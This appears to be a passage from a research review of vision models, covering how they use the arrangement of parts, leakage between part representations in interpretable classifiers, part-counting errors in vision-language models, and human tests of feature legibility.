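The best test of current models keeps the pieces of an image and changes only their arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures in which both pictures use the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

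The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and gradually removes it. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once for the current picture with the prompt for a wolf and once for the picture with its pieces rearranged and the prompt for an elephant. The researchers put the second estimate back into the original order, added it to the first and used the sum to update the picture. Gradually, the pieces came to look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

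The test has 72 pairs of pictures, showing nine kinds of animal. A model earns credit for a pair only if it identifies both pictures. Because both contain the same pieces, a model that ignored their order would give the same answer to both, so it could identify one picture in every pair and still score zero. Random guessing would earn credit for one pair in 81, or 1.2%.

| Model | What it learned from | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pairs with both pictures right |
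|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet-33 | category labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |

SigLIP is a Google model that, like CLIP, learned to match pictures with text. It has the same basic design as the supervised transformer and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but it solved 56 pairs while the supervised transformer solved only 17. ResNet-50 solved 12. Of all 86 models, versions of DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP (another model trained with text) scored highest, approaching the score of people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. So the poor results for older classifiers don't apply to vision models in general.

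Rearranging the pieces creates new local patterns along the seams, and a model might rely on these instead of the overall arrangement. Doshi and colleagues tested three BagNets, which are convolutional networks that can only combine information within small windows, at most 33 pixels wide in the largest version. The three solved between one and four pairs, so seam patterns that small are not enough for the task. A larger feature that spans a seam, such as a whole ear, could still help a model that is otherwise largely insensitive to the arrangement.

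### Where the arrangement enters

Doshi and colleagues restricted DINOv2's attention at different depths to find out which connections between patches matter. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, and in the other, only to patches further away.

The anagram score fell sharply when the middle layers could use only nearby patches, but changed little when they could use only distant ones. Each anagram piece is at least four of DINOv2's patches wide, so a patch that can draw only on those within two steps gets most of its information from its own piece. The early and late layers depended much less on distant patches. Blocking distant patches had a smaller effect in the supervised transformer, as expected of a model that makes less use of arrangement.

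The researchers also compared how similarly a model represents different pictures at each layer. In the early layers of a large EVA-CLIP model, the representations of a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces were more alike than those of two wolves made from different pieces. Shortly after the middle of the network, representations of the same animal began to grow more similar, and by the end, sharing pieces had no effect on how similar two pictures' representations were. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar representations in every layer.

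This is good evidence that some current models use the arrangement of image regions, but weaker evidence that they represent relations between parts. The pieces are squares, which may contain half an ear or the join between two legs, and Doshi and colleagues note that their test does not directly address how wholes are composed of parts. Rearranging 16 pieces also greatly changes both their relations to one another and their positions in the frame, so a model that recorded only what is at each position could do well. Malhotra and colleagues' comparison would be the right one to repeat on DINOv2 and SigLIP, because it compares relational changes with other changes to the same objects.

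### Solid shape in people and networks

Two studies from 2026 compare people and networks on three-dimensional shape. The first, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026), used computer models of 100 objects, such as elephants, mugs and telephones, each covered in the texture of something else. Every picture had two versions: one with realistic shading, including the shadows that parts of an object cast on each other, and one that was a flat silhouette filled with the same texture.

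The five networks were three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and Swin (which computes attention within small windows). On average, the networks identified 35% of the flat shapes and 46% of the shaded ones, while people identified 87% and 92%.

The more informative difference was that shading helped people only when the viewpoint was unusual. It raised their accuracy from 85% to 94% on views such as an elephant seen from behind, but left it at 95% on familiar ones. The networks improved on both, but more on familiar views (12 points) than on unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's solid structure when the outline is ambiguous, whereas for networks it is another surface pattern, most useful when it resembles the training images.

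The study examines networks trained on category labels and has no results for DINOv2 or SigLIP. It also tests arrangement only indirectly. An elephant's solid structure includes the position of its trunk, but someone could identify the elephant from the trunk's shape alone.

In *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026) showed objects as rotating clouds of up to 1,024 points, without surfaces. They compared people with two networks built for such data. DGCNN, a convolutional network, repeatedly compares each point with the points whose features are most similar. Point Transformer uses attention among points that are close together in space and reduces the number of points from one stage to the next.

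With only a fifth of the points, people were right 86% of the time, Point Transformer 87% and DGCNN 49%. When the researchers rebuilt the objects from coarser and coarser blocks, accuracy declined gradually for people and Point Transformer, while DGCNN's held steady and then dropped suddenly. Across all the experiments, Point Transformer's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.62, compared with 0.53 for DGCNN.

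The experiment on arrangement supports this contrast less well. Fu and colleagues moved the labelled parts of aeroplanes, cars, chairs, lamps and tables to random positions. They kept a scrambled object only if one of the two networks still gave the object its original label, so each network could be tested fairly only on the objects selected using the other.

| Scrambled objects chosen with | People | DGCNN | Point Transformer |
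|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | 70.0% | label unchanged by design | 64% |
| Point Transformer | 75.2% | 74% | label unchanged by design |

People had correctly identified about 97.5% of the intact objects. Scrambling seems to harm Point Transformer more than DGCNN, so Point Transformer probably relies more on how the parts are arranged. But on each network's fair test, DGCNN was about as accurate as people, and Point Transformer was somewhat less accurate. Neither network's mistakes were clearly correlated with people's. People also did far better here than on Baker and colleagues' scrambled silhouettes, probably in part because they could pick a name from a list rather than think of one.

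### Architecture, training task or data

A network might be insensitive to how an object's parts are arranged because its design cannot represent relations between them, because its training task doesn't reward doing so, or because it was trained on too few images or the wrong kind.

Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2023) favour the first explanation in *For deep networks, the whole equals the sum of the parts*, arguing that networks need additional machinery to encode abstract relations. The experiments with dots and polygons support this view, because the task required learning a relation and the two networks still learned something narrower. The BagNets show that a network's design can almost entirely prevent it from using arrangement, by processing distant regions separately.

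Design also mattered in the point-cloud study, where the steps that reduce the number of points had more effect than attention. Removing attention from Point Transformer lowered its accuracy only slightly, while removing those steps made it much worse on sparse clouds. Adding such steps to DGCNN raised its accuracy from 49% to 83% when it was given a fifth of the points. Fu and colleagues conclude that these steps force a network to summarise larger and larger regions. This is better supported as an explanation for tolerance of missing points than for sensitivity to arrangement, because they don't report separately how the altered networks did on scrambled objects.

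The gap between SigLIP and the supervised transformer on the anagrams must come mainly from their training, since the two models share a basic architecture.

A network that can learn shape may not do so if its training task can be solved without it. Jarvers and Neumann (2024) showed this in *Teaching deep networks to see shape* with simple images, including pairs of bars that formed either an L or a T. When colour or texture also predicted the answer during training, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformers learned the colour or texture, and scored at or very near chance when only shape remained. When trained on plain grey shapes, VGG-19 reached 84% on the letters, and small convolutional networks came close to 100%.

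Jarvers and Neumann attribute the preference to the way training averages weight changes over many images. Red shapes all produce similar changes, which add up, while the changes that would improve shape detection vary more from image to image and partly cancel out. A small network in which neighbouring positions compete for activation was less affected. After training on coloured rectangles, it distinguished upright grey rectangles from flat ones 86.5% of the time, but its accuracy on the letters was only 64%. The researchers acknowledge that the letters are also an imperfect test of relations, because the junction where the bars meet is enough to distinguish an L from a T.

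Cutler and colleagues found a similar unused ability in ViT. It identified 62% of the shaded objects by shape at first and 97.7% after further training of only its last layer, so the earlier layers already contained the necessary information. But that training included most of the test pictures and all 100 objects, so the network may partly have learned those particular shapes.

The kind of training data seems to matter less than one might expect. Training on pictures with altered textures makes networks favour shape when shape and texture conflict, but Doshi and colleagues found that it had little or no effect on the anagram score. Malhotra and colleagues trained networks on relations, but the networks did not become sensitive to relations in general. Both results come from networks that learned from category labels.

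The effect of the amount of training data is harder to isolate. Jarvers and Neumann's transformers learned nothing from grey shapes when they started from random weights, but succeeded after training on ImageNet. Of Cutler and colleagues' five networks, ViT depended least on texture and Swin most, but ViT was trained on about 300 times as many images as Swin and its attention also reaches across the whole picture. Doshi and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained on about a billion images, and none was among the top scorers, so a large collection of images is not enough by itself. SigLIP and the supervised transformer differ in both training task and data. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train one transformer design on the same images with labels, with captions and with neither, and test each version on the anagrams.

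## Whether evidence credited to a part comes from that part

A feature that is active on a bird's wing shows where in its grid of patches a network holds some information, but not which pixels that information came from. Attention mixes information between patches, so the vector for a wing patch may also encode the colour of the head. When information from elsewhere in the image enters the representation of a part in this way, it is called leakage. Because of leakage, a network could identify a cardinal from its "wing" vectors while depending on the head.

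Leakage matters most for classifiers that show which parts led to their answers. A prototype-based classifier learns vectors that stand for typical parts of each category, and scores an image by how closely its regions match them. When ProtoPNet (2019) labels a photograph "cardinal", it can show which region matched the crest of a cardinal from its training images, and how much that match added to the score. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT apply the idea to vision transformers. The part-discovery method PDiscoFormer also predicts from one vector per part. All of these explanations depend on the vectors at a region describing that region.

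### What a wing vector contains about the head

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested whether the patch vectors within a part describe only that part. They ran photographs of birds and faces through a frozen network and, in each photograph, averaged the patch vectors within each part. For each part, they then trained a linear classifier on the averaged vectors to predict the labelled attributes of every part, such as the colour of the head. If a vector describes only its own part, the head's vector should predict the head's attributes much better than the wing's vector does. Part specificity is the difference in mean average precision between predicting a part's attributes from its own vector and predicting them from other parts' vectors.

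Part specificity could also be low without any information passing between parts, since a bird with a black head often has black wings. The researchers therefore repeated the test with attention blocked between parts, so that each vector could use only its own part's patches.

| Network | Birds, normal attention | Birds, parts isolated | Faces, normal attention | Faces, parts isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
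| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Isolating the parts multiplied part specificity by 4 to 15 on faces. The effect was smaller on birds, and slight for the masked autoencoder, probably because the colours of a bird's parts are related, while wearing a hat has little to do with smiling. None of these networks had trained on isolated parts, which should make all the predictions worse, including those from the right part. The gap between the right part and the others still widened, which is good evidence of leakage.

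Leakage can also affect where a method draws part boundaries. Aniraj and colleagues trained a part-discovery method to predict attributes. When a patch's vector contains information from other patches, a few patches on the wing are enough to predict everything about the wing, so training doesn't reward the method for covering all of it. A second stage that processed each part alone removed this shortcut, and agreement with CUB's labels rose from an ARI of 50.3 to 73.9, with the labels merged into seven regions. Some of the disagreement between discovered parts and human ones may therefore come from leakage rather than from how the network groups patches.

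A medical classifier that relies on the wrong region could be dangerous. It might, for example, recognise a lung condition from the tube that doctors inserted to treat it. For a network trained on chest X-rays, the region with the strongest evidence for a finding overlapped the area marked by radiologists 53% of the time. Isolating the regions raised this to 62%, but the strongest evidence still often came from the wrong place, so leakage is only part of the problem.

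### The isolation audit

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much such classifiers' answers depend on leakage. They ran each region that appears in an explanation through the trained classifiers by itself, deleting all other patches so that attention could not reach them. They then retrained the last layers and the output step under the same restriction to see how much of the lost accuracy each design could recover.

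They also measured leakage by changing the pixels. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that a classifier credits to region n of image x. Let xₙ be the image with every region except n removed, and x₋ₙ the image with only region n removed. To remove a region, they replaced it with the average colour, a blurred copy or noise. The two measures are

cross-part conflation = Σ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = Σ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

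where the sums run over the regions. The first measures how much a region's evidence changes when the other regions disappear. The second measures how much evidence the classifier still credits to a region that is no longer there.

Suppose a classifier credits 4 points to a bird's head and 6 to its wing. The head gets 3 points when only the head is visible, and the wing gets 4 when only the wing is visible. The scores drop by 1 and 2 points, so the conflation is (1 + 2)/10, or 30%. If the head's region still gets 3.5 points when the head is covered, and the wing's region still gets 4.5 when the wing is covered, the retained evidence is (3.5 + 4.5)/10, or 80%.

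The table gives the results for CUB, in percent. The last two columns are averages over 200 test images, with the average colour as the replacement. Zhu, Fan and colleagues published the fifth classifier in 2025 and built its prototypes from the features of a large pretrained network.

| Classifier | Accuracy as published | Accuracy with regions isolated | Accuracy after retraining | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence |
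|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| Zhu, Fan and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 20.7 | 85.6 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 |

Isolation lowered accuracy by 33 points for both PDiscoFormer and the classifier of Zhu, Fan and colleagues, by 40 for ProtoPNet and by 48 for ProtoPFormer. ProtoViT lost 82 points, which left it almost at chance among 200 species. SOP, which already processes groups of image features separately, lost only 5 points, and after retraining it was more accurate than before isolation. But it chooses new groups for each image, so they don't correspond to parts that recur across birds.

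These drops in accuracy overstate how much the classifiers rely on leakage, because the networks had never processed isolated regions. After retraining, PDiscoFormer was only 3.7 points below its original accuracy, so its parts contain nearly all the information it needs, even though the original classifier didn't get that information from the parts alone. ProtoViT's drop also depends on which regions it has to use. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the parts from their own model, it reached 44.8%, which is still 38 points below its original accuracy. Slightly more than half of its drop therefore came from its choice of regions.

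Tomczyk and colleagues measured how much of a part's original evidence models still credit to it after a flat colour has replaced it. Over 200 images, the average was 66% to 86% for five part- and prototype-based classifiers and 5.9% for their own model. The examples they show are somewhat more extreme, at 75% to 95% for existing models and 3% for theirs.

Some of this retained evidence may not be leakage. A classifier that scores regions by similarity may give some points to any region, even a blank one. ProtoViT may do this. Removing a part left 82.5% of the evidence credited to it, and removing the other parts changed that evidence by only 9.8%. Either the same information is available from the part and from the other parts, or much of the score is a baseline that depends on neither.

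Another of their tests is less open to this objection. They compared each part's claimed contribution with how much the classifier's output changed when they removed that part from the image. A constant baseline would not affect the ranking of the parts. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the new classifier and at most 0.34 for the existing ones. In the existing classifiers, removing a part with a large claimed contribution often has little effect.

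### Encoding parts and pairs separately

The new model, IsoPartFormer, prevents leakage by design. It first separates the object from the background and divides it into six parts, without part labels. For each part, it shifts the patches' position codes to center the part in the grid, runs those patches through DINOv2 without the rest of the image, and averages the results into one vector. To let parts interact, it takes each of the 15 pairs, joins the two parts' vectors from an intermediate layer, and runs them together through the last few layers to get one vector for the pair.

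Each category c has a learned prototype for every part and every pair. If f is the vector for a part, P the category's prototype for it, w the share of the object that the part covers and s a learned scale, the part adds

s · w · (cos(f, P) − 1)

to the category's score. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so a perfect match adds nothing and a mismatch subtracts. Pairs contribute in the same way, except that each has an equal weight. Suppose s = 10 and the head covers a fifth of the bird, with a cosine of 0.9 for "cardinal" and 0.6 for "blue jay". The head then adds −0.2 to one score and −0.8 to the other, so it favours the cardinal by 0.6, and this difference can only have come from the head's own pixels.

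Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of an object with the same part from a bird or other object of a different category. That part's score then favoured the new category in 57% to 80% of cases and the original category in at most 0.5%. The scores for the other parts barely changed.

Isolation reduced accuracy only slightly. On CUB, IsoPartFormer reached 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the same model with full attention, and the loss on aircraft and cars was at most 3.2 points. Across 11 datasets it averaged 94.3%, slightly above the 93.7% of the best classifier that leaks, but it used a much larger version of DINOv2. With a network the same size as that classifier's, it averaged 93.0%.

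Isolating the parts of an unmodified DINOv2 lowered accuracy on CUB by 0.7 points, and then adding the pairs raised it by 0.8. On the quarter of images where the parts alone were most ambiguous, the pairs added 2.9 points. Fine-tuning the model to recognise species, with full attention instead of isolation, raised the cross-part conflation from 8.2% to 20.4%.

Because IsoPartFormer centres every part before it joins any pair, its scores for parts and pairs seem to leave out where one part lies relative to another, a limitation that its accuracy does not reveal. A bird with its tail above its head might therefore score much like an ordinary one. The model clearly depends on its parts, but its success on these datasets suggests that recognising a species hardly requires knowing how they are arranged.

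### Whether drawing on context is a fault

A wing is easier to recognise as part of a bird than alone, so a network that ignored the rest of the bird would lose useful evidence. Takishita and colleagues' results for CLIP show that this context helps. People also use the whole object, as De Winter and Wagemans' students did when they divided outlines they recognised into parts. Neither experiment measured how much a person's impression of a wing depends on the head, so the results can't show whether networks mix evidence from different parts more than people do.

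How serious leakage is depends on what the network uses from the rest of the image. If the context only helps to identify a patch as part of a tail, the patch's vector still represents the tail. But if the wing's vector contains the colour of the head, and the classifier counts that colour in the wing's score, it is false to say that the wing supported the answer, though the network may still represent both parts well.

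Leakage is therefore strong evidence against these explanations but only weak evidence against the claim that the network has parts. PDiscoFormer's recovery after retraining supports this reading, as does the loss of only 0.7 points when DINOv2's parts are isolated. A good deal of leakage is tolerable for someone who only wants to find wings in photographs, but not for someone who wants to know whether changing the wing would change a classifier's answer, who needs to test that directly.

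### Switching off units and editing features

One direct test is to change the network's activations without changing the picture. In 2020, Bau, Zhu and colleagues switched off units in a network that recognises scenes. When they switched off the 20 units that mattered most for ski resorts, the network was little better than guessing at telling ski resorts from other scenes, but its accuracy on the other scenes hardly changed. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off the units for trees removed trees from the pictures. Switching on the units for doors added a door to a wall but not to the sky, so the effect of these units depends on the surrounding part of the picture.

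Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, edited features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. They encode a patch's vector x as a list of feature activations, change one of these, and decode the list back into a vector. An autoencoder never reproduces x exactly, so they also add back the error it made before the edit. Everything except the edited feature then cancels. If its activation changes from a to a′ and its direction is v, the new vector is

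x′ = x + (a′ − a)v

For example, if x = (2.1, 1.0), v = (1, 0) and a = 2, switching the feature off gives (0.1, 1.0). The rest of the network then runs on the edited vectors, and the researchers compare its output with the original output.

Editing features for bird markings changed which species the model predicted. In a model that labels every region of a scene, suppressing the feature for sand or grass affected that label but left the rest of the scene intact. These edits show that a feature has a causal effect on the output, which a map of where the feature is active cannot show. Sharma's aircraft study found that not every feature has such an effect.

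Editing a feature doesn't show which pixels it depends on. Suppose switching off a "red wing" feature on the wing's patches changes the answer from "cardinal" to "sparrow". The answer depends on that feature, but attention may have brought the redness from the head. To rule this out, researchers would also have to cover or repaint the wing and check that the feature responds. Tomczyk and colleagues' measures provide an equivalent check for the evidence a classifier credits to a whole region, but no one seems to have combined such a check with feature editing for features that match human parts.

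### Five legs and the answer "four"

Pictures of animals with an extra leg test whether a model's answer depends on the visible parts or on the animal's category. For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had an image generator draw familiar animals from the side and then add one leg. People rejected unclear pictures, leaving 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. The researchers asked five vision-language models how many legs each animal had.

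The models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right about every unaltered picture in a preliminary check. When the animals had an extra leg, the models were right for 2.5% of the mammals and 1.0% of the birds. Their accuracy averaged 17% across seven kinds of altered picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, and about three quarters of all answers fit the familiar version. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so both the background and the animal itself contributed to the errors.

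Those scores are now out of date. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 128 questions from the same collection, covering all its kinds of picture. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, scored 74.7%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62.8% and GPT-6 Luna scored 50.8%. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are not among their makers' strongest models. The evidence for the strongest models is anecdotal. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* reports that GPT and Gemini now correctly count the fingers in a test picture of a hand, while Claude Fable does not.

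A larger set of pictures shows that models still tend to give the usual number of parts for an object instead of the number shown, though less than before. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of one part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores use the majority answer of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. The usual number for the object accounted for 77% of the models' wrong answers on altered pictures.

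The models wrongly gave the usual number of parts more often when a part had been removed (64% to 67% of pictures) than when parts had been added (22% to 36%). Apparently, a model that relies on the object's category is more likely to count a missing leg than to overlook an extra one.

The category seems to come from the picture, not the question, since replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The models' attention to those parts was also higher when they answered correctly. When Alzahrani and colleagues increased that attention in 14 models, accuracy rose by 3.3 points. This suggests the models had some unused information about the parts, but the gain is small and comes from the best of 12 settings for each model.

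Sometimes the model doesn't represent the parts in enough detail. Zhang and colleagues looked closely at two of the animals, partly because Qwen3.8-27B usually got them wrong.

| Model | Five-legged wolf, correct runs | Three-legged bird, correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with an enlarged picture | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B edited to process pictures more finely | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
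| Four Claude and GPT models | 3 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

The original model represented the wolf's legs with 36 vectors, and the edited model used 910. With its coarser view, the original model described the wolf as a normal walking dog. It may never have separated the five legs, so its answer of "four" for this picture doesn't show that it ignored a fifth leg it had represented.

Given a picture of an Audi with five rings in its logo, the model still answered "four" in all five runs after an edit that gave it a finer view. A second edit, which made the model count what was visible instead of relying on the usual number, changed the answer. Over all 128 questions, the finer view alone raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 74.7% to 78.4%, the counting edit alone raised it to 81.0%, and both together raised it to 91.1%. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore suggest two separate causes of the same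 wrong answer. The model can have too little detail about the parts, and it can fail to use the detail it has.

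## Whether people can locate and name what a feature stands for

A feature is legible if a person can correctly tell what it stands for, and the direct way to find out is to test people. Matching features to labels is a less direct test. A feature can match a label by accident, and one that people would understand at once, such as the feature for animals' foreheads, may have no label.

Testing whether people can name a feature requires care, because several descriptions can seem to fit it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only for the dogs and the cat. A judge who sees only those three pictures would think "animal" fits as well as "pet", because nothing shows that the neuron is inactive for the bear. People who name a feature from the images that activate it most strongly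 have the same problem.

Asking people whether they can interpret a feature does not show whether their interpretation is correct. Raters in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* answered this question with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", but the study did not check whether those who answered "Yes" were right about what the feature stood for.

### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that strongly activate one filter of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. Participants also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that strongly activates the filter. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. Ten people were right 92% of the time when the examples were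 photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the filter. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images when participants saw only a single example image.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave this task to more than 1,900 online workers, using 767 units from nine networks. People were right about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were photographs. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve accuracy.

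People chose between photographs from the extremes of each unit's activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues tried slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, starting at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned what kinds of images activate a unit most strongly, but not much about when it responds in general.

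Participants can also find the right answer without understanding the unit. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that people could solve by noticing that the unit had nothing to do with monkeys and picking the other photograph. To make this shortcut harder to use, the researchers chose the weakly activating examples from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, though they acknowledge that this only partly removed it. With this change, people were right 76.2% of the time for single units of ResNet-50 and 85.1% for directions from a learned dictionary. For VGG-16, the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%. The dictionary was not learned with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but the results support the raters' impression that learned features are clearer than neurons.

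*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, measured how much the shortcut raises scores in the original task. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

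Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for this transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But the two models practically tie, at 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for the transformer, if each difference is divided by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. With either correction, ResNet-50's original three-point lead is not evidence that its units are more legible.

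### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks in which people could not reach the answer by ruling out a second image. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S were trained on category labels, and the other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were the same size as ViT-B. They trained an SAE on the final patch vectors of each network. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs from different broad classes, they picked the three features that mattered most to a linear classifier. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

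For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, which repeatedly hides random areas of an image and records how the feature's activation changes. A heatmap therefore marks the areas that affect the feature. Because of leakage, these may differ from the patches where the feature is active.

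In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active. In the second, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After excluding people who failed practice trials or attention checks, or who took an unusual amount of time, the researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

The score for a click comes from the heatmap of the new image. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and m the share whose value is no higher than the heatmap's mean. Then

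s = 0.5 · p/m, if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. A click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the others scores 0.75 if the feature covers a small area, with 80% of the pixels below the mean, but 0.9 if the feature is so spread out that only half the pixels are below the mean.

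Random clicking would score 0.75 − m/2 on average, which is 0.5 for the spread-out feature but 0.35 for the small one, so the formula gives random clicks lower scores on small features. People who don't understand the feature at all may still beat this average by clicking on the main object. The paper reports a control with uninformative examples for the older task but not for this one.

The descriptions were scored for plausibility and agreement. The plausibility score comes from CLIP, which compared each description with small crops around the hottest point in the nine photographs. Descriptions of unrelated features average 0.19. The agreement score comes from a language model, which measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

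| Network | Training | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | category labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | category labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

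Click scores are multiplied by 100. Click scores and the two description scores are medians, while confidence is an average. ViT-B did better than the four newer networks of its size on all three measures of legibility. The differences in plausibility are small, and the ranking of the newer networks depends on which model scores the descriptions. When a model called BLIP replaced CLIP as the scorer, CLIP's features fell from first to third among the four.

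Using ImageNet may have favoured the supervised networks. The SAEs, the test photographs and the choice of important features all relied on it, and networks trained to sort photographs by category probably have features that follow those categories. Such features would be easy to name and find in ImageNet photographs. Repeating the study with other kinds of images would show how much of the gap remains.

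### Confidence without understanding

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but these features scored lowest for clicks and agreement and second lowest for plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, though average confidence varied little between networks, from 3.38 to 3.68. Yet DINOv2's click score was 15 points below ViT-B's. Ratings of how clear a feature seems are therefore a poor way to compare networks. Much of the evidence that DINOv2 represents parts comes from selected pictures of its features, and this result is a reason to treat those pictures with caution. Someone who feels sure that a feature stands for wings should check whether they can predict where it will be active in new photographs.

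### Focal features and task performance

The networks with the most legible features were those whose features depended on small areas of the image. Colin and colleagues measured this with a formula that compares two ways of adding up a heatmap's values x over its n pixels:

H = (√n − Σx/√(Σx²)) / (√n − 1)

H is 1 if a single pixel has all the heat and 0 if every pixel has the same amount. For a row of four pixels, the heatmap (1, 1, 0, 0) has an H of 0.59. The average H of each network's features correlated with the click score at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82.

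The heatmap (1, 0, 0, 1) also gives H = 0.59, so H measures how few pixels matter but not whether they lie together. Colin and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps compress as image files, since connected regions compress better than scattered ones. The correlations were in the same direction as those for H, but only the one with agreement was significant.

DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, had a click score almost nine points higher than DINOv2's. This fits the idea that focal features are more legible, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

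By contrast, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did on the forced-choice task. Both results could be right. The earlier analysis compared individual units, and participants did not have to identify where in the image a unit was active. The newer correlations compare averages for whole networks, so they do not show that the focal features within a network are the legible ones.

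Performance on other tasks did not significantly predict how legible a network's features were. The click score's correlation was −0.48 with accuracy on ImageNet, −0.54 with labelling the regions of a scene and 0.12 with judging whether two patches belong to the same object. With only six networks, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant. The correlation between plausibility and labelling regions was −0.77. The data therefore cannot rule out a trade-off in which more capable networks have less legible features. The paper also reports more than 30 correlations, so one or two could reach significance by chance.

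### Agreement with human similarity judgements

Legible features were also more common in networks that group objects in broadly the way people do. The human data come mainly from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. About 12,000 people made 4.7 million judgements, each time choosing the odd one out of three pictures. Given a buffalo, a spider and some grass, for example, most people would presumably choose the grass. Networks' agreement with these judgements correlated with all three measures of legibility at 0.84 or 0.85. A second set of coarse judgements gave correlations of 0.6 to 0.71, none significant.

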